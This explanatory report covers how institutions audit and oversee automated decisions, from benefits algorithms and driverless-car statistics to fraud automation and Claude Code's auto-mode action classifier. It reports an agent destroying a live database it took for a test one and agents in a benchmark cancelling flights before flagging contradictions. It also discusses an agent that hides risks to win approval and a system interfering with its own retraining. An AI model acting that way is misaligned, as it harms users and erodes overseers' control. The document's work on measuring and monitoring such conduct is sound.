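| True error rate | Chance of finding three or more wrong files in ten |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 44% | 89% |
| 85% | More than 99.99% |

So the agency would have run little risk of suspending a reasonably good program, and almost none of missing one as bad as MiDAS. At three hours per file, the audit would have taken 30 hours, less than one investigator's working week. Even a sample of three files would have had a 99.7% chance of including at least one false accusation. The agency did not need to tell a 2% error rate from a 3% one, which would have taken more than a thousand files.

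An audit's result depends on who sets the standard. Auditors who applied MiDAS's own decision trees would have found no mistakes, and auditors who accepted income averaging would have confirmed every Robodebt. A lawyer could find Robodebt's flaw by reading the rule, without sampling any cases. Supporters of institutional review can therefore accept the case for measurement and still insist that someone outside the program must decide what counts as an error and have the power to stop the program.

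### Justification before approval

Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions before adopting it. In the first stage, the agency writes a report explaining why it should use the algorithm. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the tool. For other uses, whether the agency should use the algorithm depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed tests of accuracy and fairness on the specific task, and outsiders can inspect its code and data. The agency must provide stronger evidence when an error would have graver consequences.

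| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm helping where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm helping where research shows a benefit |

A well-tested program could check whether an income is below a fixed limit with almost no human involvement, because the check requires little discretion. Judging whether a claimant meant to deceive requires a good deal of discretion, and MiDAS was also untrustworthy, so according to this table, only people should have decided who had committed fraud.

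If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also show that they can. It should assume that oversight doesn't work unless it has evidence that it does. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the tool, and monitoring after the launch. The agency might check, for example, whether officials override the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another.

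In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology after a published report and a public meeting. State and federal agencies could use the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes its proposal, takes comments and justifies the final version. Courts often check whether the agency considered the comments.

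The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended similar but milder measures. It wanted departments to publish their algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and asked the government to consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal rulings.

### What reviewers of AI agents need

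Companies that use AI agents face a similar problem when they tell users to check the agents' work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that such products are designed around the agent and leave the user poorly placed to oversee it. Users have their own work to finish while they judge whether each action is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests for approval, users stop paying attention to what they approve. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they also lose skills they no longer use.

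Training could make this worse. Developers often use people's reactions to improve their models. Suppose one version of an agent explains the risks of its plans, and users approve 80% of them. Another version leaves out the risks and gets 95% approval. A developer who treats approval as success will favour the second version, and its users will have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not document a case of it happening.

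Under one proposal, developers and employers would share responsibility for making oversight work. Developers could have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, since people tend to stick to the first answer they are given. They could also group related changes so that users can judge them together, and have software do the checks that need no judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also choose reviewers who know the subject and gain nothing from approving the result, and drop targets that reward speed.

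An employer can test whether these measures help by planting known errors in the agent's output. If a reviewer catches eight of 20, the catch rate is about 40%, and the employer can order a rest, more training or a different arrangement. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate staff.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, they argue, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. Better explanations, which others expect to solve the problem, can increase misplaced trust, and tired users may not read them. These replies are reasonable, but most of the proposed remedies come from research on other kinds of automation. Green's demand for evidence before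 adoption applies to these remedies too. If a company tests its reviewers with all the remedies in place and they still miss most planted errors, it should not count on the reviewers as a safeguard.

### When institutions fail

Robodebt is a difficult case for supporters of institutional review. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite several inquiries by regulators and oversight agencies. Elected ministers were responsible for it, so democratic control did not guarantee protection either. A majority may even support a harsh scheme that affects only people on benefits.

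The US Department of Labor found that Michigan's fraud procedures violated federal law, but it reported this three months after the state agency had turned off automatic fraud decisions. Holding leaders responsible afterwards also proved difficult. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit appeals court ruled in favour of two agency supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

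Approval can also be slow, and delay does harm if the new system is better than the old one. If the benefits agency's clerks wrongly decide 4% of a million claims a year and a program would get only 2% wrong, each year of delay leads to 20,000 more mistakes.

A review board also cannot stop an individual harmful act. An agent that passed every test in March can still delete the wrong customer records in June. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work on agents, particularly when their actions are irreversible.

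Supporters reply that Robodebt's overseers could only criticise a scheme that was already running. Under Green's proposal, officials would have had to publish the averaging rule and defend it before sending the first debt notice, which might well have stopped the scheme. Green faults existing policies for assuming without evidence that human oversight works, yet offers no trial showing that two-stage approval leads to better decisions.

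The objection about delay is easier to answer. Green would require approval only above a certain level of stakes, and an agency can gather evidence while it waits. It could run the program on a random sample of claims without acting on the program's answers, while caseworkers decide the same claims as usual. Auditors could then check both sets of answers against the law.

Supporters have to borrow from the other positions to deal with single harmful acts. A review board can require approval before permanent deletions, or deny the agent access to customer records. It also needs regular sampling audits, because a program that was sound when approved may not stay sound. The auditors should not report to the managers whose program they are checking. People wrongly refused benefits still need a right of appeal, and an official with the power to suspend the rule should see the results.

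## When an error rate is known well enough to rely on

An official who can suspend a program needs to know how much evidence would justify letting it run. Suppose the benefits agency has tested a new program on some claims, and caseworkers who decided the same claims afresh found no mistakes. The program's error rate is probably not zero, but the clean record rules out very high rates. The more claims the test included, the lower the rates it can rule out.

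### What a clean record proves

Let *p* be the error rate and *n* the number of independent cases. Each case has a chance of 1 − *p* of being right, so the chance that all of them are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

When *n* is large, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

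| Cases without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Checking ten random files would have been enough to expose Michigan's MiDAS, which was wrong most of the time. But a sample that small can't show that a program is reliable, because a program that is wrong in a quarter of cases could still get all ten right.

The more errors the agency finds, the more cases it needs to show that the rate is below 0.1%: about 3,000 if it finds no errors, 4,700 if it finds one and 6,300 if it finds two.

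The cases also have to be independent. If the agency tests the program on 3,000 claims from workers laid off by one factory on the same day, it has in effect tested one situation many times. Similarly, the five alarms that Petrov saw all had the same cause.

### Software that must almost never fail

For some systems, an error rate of 0.1% would be disastrous. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines software for uses such as aircraft control, where engineers may require a chance of failure of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this standard would fail once every ten billion hours on average, so engineers testing a single copy could expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they could expect to wait 114 years,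 and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

One shortcut engineers have looked at is to fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

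Faster testing works for some slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 months. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at the same speed would take over a million years.

A third approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to find the same problems hard. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

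Engineers also cannot confirm by testing that versions of good software fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably still contain no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent and that the system was far more reliable than it was.

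Safety standards have not resolved this difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for software at the strictest safety level, but also acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are easier to measure than flight software because human drivers, the usual benchmark, crash fairly often. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculated from the zero-error bound that a driverless fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles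 per hour.

To estimate a self-driving fleet's death rate to within 20%, analysts would need about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the fleet's death rate matched that of human drivers. A safer fleet would need even more miles because its deaths would be rarer. Injuries and crashes are 70 to 170 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's rate is no higher than the human rate.

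*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that this and other estimates in the billions of miles relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposed a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. Exact methods help, but a fleet with one death on its record would still need about 435 million miles to show that it was no worse than human drivers, and a fleet with three would need about 710 million.

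When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now runs driverless taxis in several American cities and reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

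These differences are too large to be luck. In the data to March 2026, Waymo counted 47 fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark, a reduction of 94%, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. The 95% upper limit for a count of three is below eight. The benchmark is also an estimate, but it would have to be too high by a factor of six to reverse the result.

The evidence is more uneven for particular kinds of crash. Waymo gives these figures for crashes in which an airbag went off:

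| Kind of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 241 | 12 | Yes |
| Front to rear | 57 | 34 | Yes |
| One vehicle alone | 54 | 0 | Yes |
| Following an earlier crash | 30 | 19 | No |
| Side to side | 23 | 3 | Yes |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 | No |

Deaths are the hardest outcome to judge. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. Even if Waymo's cars had none, that would show only that they were probably no worse than human drivers. The company's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries.

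Data from a single city can also be too limited to compare rates of serious crashes. In Atlanta, 5.4 million miles were enough to show that Waymo had fewer injuries and fewer airbag crashes than human drivers. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the same serious-crash rate would have a 30% chance of having none.

Outside researchers have reached similar conclusions about crashes overall. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception. The cars also drive only on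 city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the record is a poor guide to other roads.

To build this record, Waymo had to carry passengers before anyone could know how often its cars would kill someone. Kalra and Paddock had expected some uncertainty to remain, and recommended regulations that could change as evidence came in. That approach suits a fleet that can start small, because each early failure harms a few people at most and the company can take the cars off the road.

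### What more cases cannot fix

The zero-error bound applies to the cases in the sample and to others like them. Several common problems make later cases unlike the sampled ones, or hide their outcomes.

The most familiar reason a past error rate becomes a poor guide is drift, meaning a change in the cases or the system. If parliament changes the benefit rules, 3,000 cases decided without error last year are weak evidence that the system will decide this year's claims correctly.

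Outcomes may also arrive late. Suppose 1% of a bank's payments are fraudulent, and customers report a fifth of the frauds within a week. If the bank estimates its fraud rate from the reports it has after a week, it will get only 0.2%. Including more payments of the same age would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low because most of the frauds would not have been reported yet.

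Some decisions prevent the outcome that would show whether they were correct. Blocking a payment does not show a bank whether the payment was legitimate, and millions of approved payments will not help it estimate how many honest customers it blocks. To estimate that, the bank has to investigate a random sample of the blocked payments or let a few through.

A few cases may also account for most of the losses, as wrongful refusals did for the benefits agency. If one payment in a million could bankrupt the bank, a sample of 3,000 payments would probably not include one.

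Opponents are a harder problem because they can deliberately target the cases a system gets wrong. A fraudster who discovers that a bank never questions refunds below 50 euros can request thousands of them. The bank's clean record before the discovery can't be used to predict its errors afterward. An opponent can similarly defeat a continuous sampling plan by learning when fewer items are checked.

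### Deng's rule for automating fraud control

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) deals with drift and late outcomes. A statistical model gives each payment a fraud score between 0 and 1. The bank sets two thresholds, automatically approving payments that score below the lower one, blocking those above the upper one, and sending the rest to analysts. It also sets separate limits for two kinds of error, approving a fraudulent payment and blocking an honest one.

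Deng first proves that past audits alone can never certify the present error rate. Suppose a bank uses any rule based on past outcomes and present scores to decide which payments to automate. Everything the bank has observed so far is consistent with two possibilities: every payment it automates today will turn out to be right, or every one will turn out to be wrong. The rule has the same information in both cases, so it makes the same decisions, but its error rate is zero in the first case and 100% in the second. Any guarantee that the rate is below 2%, for example, must therefore fail in the second case.

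The proof leaves one way out, which is to assume a limit on change. Deng requires the bank to declare in advance the most that the error rate could rise per day, *L*. If the audited payments are on average *g* days old, today's rate can exceed the audited one by at most *Lg*. The bank may automate an action if

*U* + *Lg* ≤ *α*,

where *U* is an upper limit on the error rate in the audited period and *α* is the highest rate the bank will accept.

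The procedure has seven steps:

1. Select payments for audit at random, each with the same known chance.
2. Use only the audits whose outcomes have arrived.
3. For each possible threshold, count the audits and errors in a period chosen beforehand, and calculate their average age.
4. Calculate *U*, add the allowance for drift, and accept the threshold only if the total is within the limit.
5. Use the highest accepted threshold for approvals and the lowest for blocking. If no threshold passes, switch that automatic action off.
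6. If the two ranges overlap, keep automatic approval and switch off automatic blocking.
7. Send everything else to analysts, and count audits of automated payments as part of their workload.

To find *U* when auditors have found *k* errors in *n* payments, let *q* = *k*/*n*. Then *U* is the largest error rate *p* for which

*n* [*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))] = ln(1/*δ*).

The expression in square brackets measures how badly a true rate of *p* would fit the sample, and *δ* is the permitted chance of a false result. With no errors, the formula reduces to *U* = 1 − *δ*^(1/*n*), which is the zero-error bound when *δ* is 5%. Because the bank tests many thresholds repeatedly, Deng divides the permitted chance among all the tests, so each must meet a much stricter standard.

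Certification takes more audits when the evidence is old, because the error rate may have drifted since. For a single test with *δ* at 5% and an error limit of 2%, the bank needs 149 audits without an error if it assumes no drift. It needs 299 if drift could have added one percentage point to the error rate since the audits, and 2,995 if drift could have added 1.9 points. If drift could have added two points, no number of audits is enough.

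Deng tested the procedure on three sets of past transactions, simulating the audits and the delays in learning their outcomes. On the first day of one test, the bank had 6,643 audits with 85 errors, a rate of 1.28%. The upper limit on the error rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% allowed. The procedure approved 2,777 payments automatically and sent 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the automatic approvals. In the end, 1.48% of the approvals were fraudulent. But the audited payments were 15 days old on average. If the manager had allowed for a rise in the error rate of even 0.01 percentage points a day, the upper limit would have been 2.06%, and the bank could not have used that threshold.

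The table gives the average results. The last three columns show how much the bank could automate if it allowed the error rate to rise by a given percentage of its limit in each period.

| Data | Limit on fraud among approvals | Automated, no drift | Human review, no drift | Automated, 1% drift | Automated, 2.5% drift | Automated, 10% drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 53.0% | 5.4% | 0% |
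| ULB-Worldline (card payments) | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 40.5% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Elliptic++ (cryptocurrency transactions) | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 0% |

Automation and review add up to more than 100% because analysts audit some automated payments. The rows are not directly comparable, since a period is a day in the first dataset, an hour in the second and a longer step in the third.

The average fraud rate among automatic approvals stayed below the limit in all three datasets. But limiting the number of errors did not control the money lost. In the card data, fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the payments approved. In the cryptocurrency data, fraud's share of the money was much smaller than its share of the transactions.

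More auditing did not always mean more work for analysts. For the online payments, analysts had to review 27.0% of cases when the bank audited 5%, because the bank had too little evidence to automate more. That share fell to 23.2% when the bank audited 10%, but rose to 37.6% when it audited 30%, because the audits themselves took up analysts' time.

If the bank understates drift, the guarantee weakens by the shortfall multiplied by the average age of the evidence. Suppose the bank assumes no drift, but the error rate is actually rising by 0.05 percentage points a day and the audits are 15 days old. Its 2% limit then works as a limit of 2.75%. Deng also tested the rule on actions whose true error rate was 5% above the limit (2.1% for a limit of 2%). In the worst cases, the rule wrongly authorised these actions 99.96% of the time when the bank ignored drift, 61% when it allowed for half of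 it, and 4% when it allowed for all of it. Allowing for one and a half times the true drift cut wrongful authorisations to 0.05%, but the rule then authorised only 1.2% of safe actions, down from 29.5%.

Everything therefore depends on *L*, which the bank cannot reliably measure. Deng tried to bound past changes from the earlier part of each dataset, but there were so few audits that the typical bound was 8 to 16 times the entire error limit. A single rule of thumb does not work either. On a fourth, synthetic dataset of account applications, Deng expected an allowance of 10% to rule out all automation, but the procedure still automated 99%.

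The method's main benefit is that a manager has to state the assumption openly before seeing the audit results. If the manager assumes no drift, the method has little advantage over simpler ones. On the card data, a fixed threshold automated 88.6% of payments with 29.1% human review and also stayed within the limit on average.

### Releasing AI answers under an error limit

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies similar statistics to AI systems that answer questions. One model writes an answer, and a second scores it and suggests corrections. The first model can then try again, up to ten times. The organisation has to choose the minimum score and how many attempts to allow. It releases the first answer that reaches that score and sends the question to an expert if none does.

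Before using the system, experts judge a sample of the answers it would release. For each combination of score and number of attempts, Cho and Sun calculate how likely it would be to find so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. They approve a combination only if this chance is very small after correcting for testing many combinations at once. They then choose the approved combination that releases the most answers. With the settings they used, the chance of choosing a combination that breaks the error limit is at most 10%.

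One test of this method used 8,495 questions about company financial reports, with an error limit of 5%. The system released an average of 2.5% of answers without review when it had 1,000 expert judgements, and 24.17% when it had 5,000. In both cases, about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

The AI was the same in both trials. The best acceptable rule, which required a perfect score within ten attempts, released 25% of answers in each. With 1,000 judgements, Cho and Sun had enough evidence to approve the rule in only three of 30 repetitions, and experts handled every question in the other 27. With 5,000 judgements, Cho and Sun could approve it in 29. The organisation needed the extra judgements to show that the rule was acceptable, much as Waymo had to drive more miles to demonstrate the safety its cars may already have had.

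The second model's confidence could not replace that evidence. When the researchers released answers that had scored at least 0.90 three times in a row, the system handled 87% of questions, but 8.2% of its answers were wrong.

The number of judgements needed rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the limit. In a simulation, 600 judgements were enough when the rate was five percentage points below the limit, but 16,300 were needed when it was one point below. Cho and Sun also prove that no method can avoid this pattern, however many unchecked answers the AI produces. On a set of 1,676 difficult questions, only about 1.5% of the answers with a perfect score were wrong, yet 800 judgements were never enough to approve any rule at the 5% limit.

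In these trials the expert judgements came mostly from the benchmark's own answers and an automatic grader, which the researchers corrected. Real experts would disagree with one another more often. Cho and Sun also assume that the AI system and the mix of questions stay the same after testing, so in Deng's terms they set *L* to zero. This assumption is reasonable for a short project with a fixed model. If the supplier updates the model, the organisation needs new expert judgements or an allowance for change.

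### When there are too few cases

Both methods need hundreds or thousands of checked outcomes. A missile warning centre will never have them for real attacks, so it has to rely on other evidence, such as simulations, drills, near misses and expert judgement.

Simulation can show how a system behaves in situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every million miles, and a driverless car hits the child in one of 200 simulations of this event. The estimated rate is then one such collision in 200 million miles. The simulator gives the collision rate per event, but data from real roads are needed to know how often the event occurs. A simulator also omits whatever its designers overlooked, as Soviet engineers overlooked sunlight on high clouds. A failure in a realistic simulation is therefore good evidence of a fault, but even a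 million successes are weak evidence that the system has no other faults.

Drills test people and procedures as well as machines. They can reveal that an officer cannot reach a deputy by telephone or that nobody knows who may stop a launch. But organisations run few of them, and even 20 drills without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%. Staff who know that an alarm is a drill may also behave differently from those who think they are about to die. Hiding from staff that it is a drill is dangerous, however. In November 1979, a training tape accidentally set off an alert.

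Near misses are more common than disasters and can show how one might start, but estimating the rate of disasters from them requires assuming a ratio between the two. American roads had about 70 reported injuries for every death in 2013, but a machine may fail in different ways from people. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers but 95% fewer with serious injuries, so using the first figure to predict the second would have given more than three times as many serious crashes as there were. With another system, the same method could predict too few disasters. Near misses may also all be of one kind, such as a warning centre's false alarms, and provide no information about other failures.

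Proof that a system complies with regulations is weaker still if the regulations were written for something else. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) noted that a driverless car could meet every US federal safety standard and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall", because the standards did not cover automated driving.

Experts can combine this evidence with their knowledge of how the system works. For example, they may recognise that two safeguards share a power supply, which no count of past failures would reveal. Their estimates of very small probabilities are harder to trust, because experts seldom find out whether such estimates were right.

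When there are few cases to go on, the estimated error rate depends heavily on which expert the organisation asks. Suppose one expert's opinion of a system counts as much as a record of one error in 1,000 cases, and another's counts as much as a record of one error in ten. After ten new cases without an error, the first would estimate the error rate at one in 1,010, or about 0.1%, and the second at one in 20, or 5%, which is about 50 times as high. After 10,000 new cases without an error, both would put it at about 0.01%, so the choice of expert would hardly matter.

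## Whether high-stakes decisions can be recognised in advance

An organisation that reviews a sample of its routine decisions and requires approval for dangerous ones must first tell them apart. In a single minute, an AI agent may correct a spelling mistake, email a customer and delete a database, and the organisation has to identify the deletion before it runs. Holding a harmless edit for a manager's approval wastes a few minutes, but if a deletion is treated as routine, next month's audit will come too late to prevent the loss.

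### A formal definition of low stakes

Under AI safety researchers' formal definition of low stakes, which dates from 2021, only a system's average behaviour over a long period matters. The definition uses three quantities:

- *T* is the number of decisions.
- *ρ* (rho) is an upper limit on how much any single decision can lose.
- *k* is the delay before correction, counted in decisions. Developers can retrain the system on the outcome of one decision in time for the decision *k* places later.

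The goal is for the system's total loss to exceed that of an aligned system (one that does what people want) by at most a constant multiple of *ρk*√*T*, written O(*ρk*√*T*).

Suppose a wrong decision at the benefits agency costs at most 300 euros, the agency decides a million claims, and it can correct its program after every claim. If the constant is 1, the limit on total losses is 300 × 1 × 1,000, or 300,000 euros, which is 30 cents a claim. After four million claims the total limit doubles, but the average falls to 15 cents. Delay quickly weakens the guarantee. If the agency can correct the program only after another 1,000 claims, about two hours' work, the limit for the first million rises to 300 million euros, the most the agency could lose by getting every claim wrong.

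When *ρ* and *k* are small enough, developers do not have to foresee every difficult case, because they can retrain the system on the cases that arise. If parliament changes the benefit rules, the program will make mistakes for a while, but each one does little harm and helps to correct the next version. This works only if people can tell good decisions from bad ones, and if the system cannot interfere with its own retraining before they act. Mathematicians have proved guarantees of this kind for simple learning problems, and researchers expect something similar for neural networks but have no proof.

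The argument fails if a single irreversible decision can destroy everything of value, because *ρ* is then as large as the total at stake and the formula permits losing all of it. The system cannot make up for the loss by learning from it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning methods with formal guarantees essentially try every action to see what works, which would be dangerous in a surgical robot. They therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of averaging the errors. A system that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

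The 2021 definition also came with a warning that small decisions can add up to a disaster. In a society with so many safeguards that any major change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days, AI systems could still do great harm if people did not understand what the steps were leading to. Retraining would not help, because nobody would mark any single step as a mistake.

### Sorting by type of action

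The simplest way to route decisions is by what the action does. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions outright, lets low-risk ones through, and sends the rest to a person. The gate's designers classify actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. If the categories are broad, the gate holds up many safe actions. Narrower categories let more safe actions through, but someone has to maintain a long list of rules.

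Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for software security, adds three more criteria: whether a person has time to review the action, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the system's inputs. These are some of the results:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Test software in an isolated environment | The machine |
| Block a suspicious source of traffic, with the block expiring automatically | The machine, within limits a person has set, while people can veto and audit |
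| Change the code that controls logins | A person, for each change |
| Change the system's requirements or the machine's limits | Always a person |

Rules like these are predictable, but the same type of action can have very different consequences. A command routinely used to delete a test database may ruin a business if it is run on the live one. Antipov (2026) reported on a Russian security news site, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, that in July 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups recovered only part of the data.

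Designers can also sort decisions by where they take effect. An agent can have more freedom inside the user's own project than outside it, because the user can restore an earlier version of a project file but cannot recall an email. As with an approval gate, the agent's passwords should set the boundary, rather than its belief about where it is working.

### Sorting by confidence

A system can also send a person the cases it is least confident about. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested a model on 1,218 questions, and it got 7.3% wrong. Among the 80% of answers in which it was most confident, only 2.6% were wrong. A reviewer who checked only the remaining 20% would have seen 64 of the 89 errors.

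A randomised trial of breast screening among about 106,000 women in Sweden provides stronger evidence. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, AI software scored each one from 1 to 10 for risk, and only those that scored 10 got a second reader. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that reading work fell by 44%, while the number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common than under the usual system. The radiologists also saw the software's advice, so the sorting may not explain the whole gain.

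Every mammogram in that trial still had at least one human reader. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimated that if nobody read the mammograms that the software scored 5 or less, radiologists would have 54% fewer to read and would miss only 1.6% of the cancers they had found. But the low-scoring group also contained 24% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, after radiologists had found nothing. Some of these may not have been visible yet. Even so, the figures suggest that cancers that are hard for people to see are often hard for the software to detect too, so a low score is least reassuring where people most need help.

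A model's confidence can fail completely as a guide to which cases need human review when the cases change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, then added simulated cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models stayed so confident that a rule sending low-confidence cases to a person would have sent almost none. Adjusting the models' confidence on clear pictures beforehand did not help. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found a similar pattern in tests that included cancer images from a hospital system the model had not seen in training. The severity of the problem depends partly on the method used to choose cases for review. With moderately blurred or noisy images, *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that measures of uncertainty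 still sorted cases better than models trained to decide when to defer.

A related problem is that AI agents often fail to notice when they should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version in which the agent should act and a slightly changed version in which it should refuse or ask. On the pairs about high-stakes actions, the best model handled both versions correctly 53% of the time. The models refused about as often when a task would change something (63%) as when it only called for a report (62%). Seven of them cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Stronger models have appeared since, but in these tests being able to do a task did not make an agent better at recognising when it shouldn't.

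### Asking for help with unfamiliar cases

A system can measure how closely a new case resembles those on which it already has human advice, instead of relying on confidence. Plaut and colleagues analyse a system that can ask a mentor for advice. They assume that the risk added by reusing the mentor's advice in a new case grows in proportion to the difference between the cases. The system acts alone when it has advice on a closely matching case and asks the mentor otherwise.

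They prove that this assumption is not enough. In the worst case, any system either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the share of cases the system asks about and its total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's can both fall towards zero. This is encouraging because the system can learn about disasters without having to cause one.

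In practice, recognising a high-stakes decision in advance depends on how the system measures resemblance to past cases. In 1983, a system that compared only the Soviet satellites' readings would have mistaken sunlit clouds for a missile launch, which was a familiar case. The mentor, the human whom the system asks for help, must also know the answer, and no officer had experience of a real attack.

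### Claude Code's auto mode

A second model can judge each action in its context. In Claude Code's auto mode, this model replaces the user who would otherwise approve actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains that fixed rules settle many cases first. They allow actions that only read or search, and edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can review and reverse. The second model judges the rest, including most commands and anything that reaches outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its judgement.

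The model blocks actions that would irreversibly destroy data, send internal data to outsiders, weaken security or bypass the safeguards on shared systems. It also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program) does not authorise the agent to delete every copy that colleagues share.

After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode hands control back to the user, who approves actions by hand. If no user is present, the program stops.

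Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and failed to block 17% of the 52. Because that sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that staff examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

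Auto mode runs a quick first check, then rechecks any action it would otherwise block. The first check alone missed fewer excessive actions (6.6%) but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. In a session of 1,000 harmless actions, that would mean 85 interruptions, instead of four with both checks. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions, which may suit someone editing a website but not someone running a hospital's records.

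Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company reports that the mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did. In its comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

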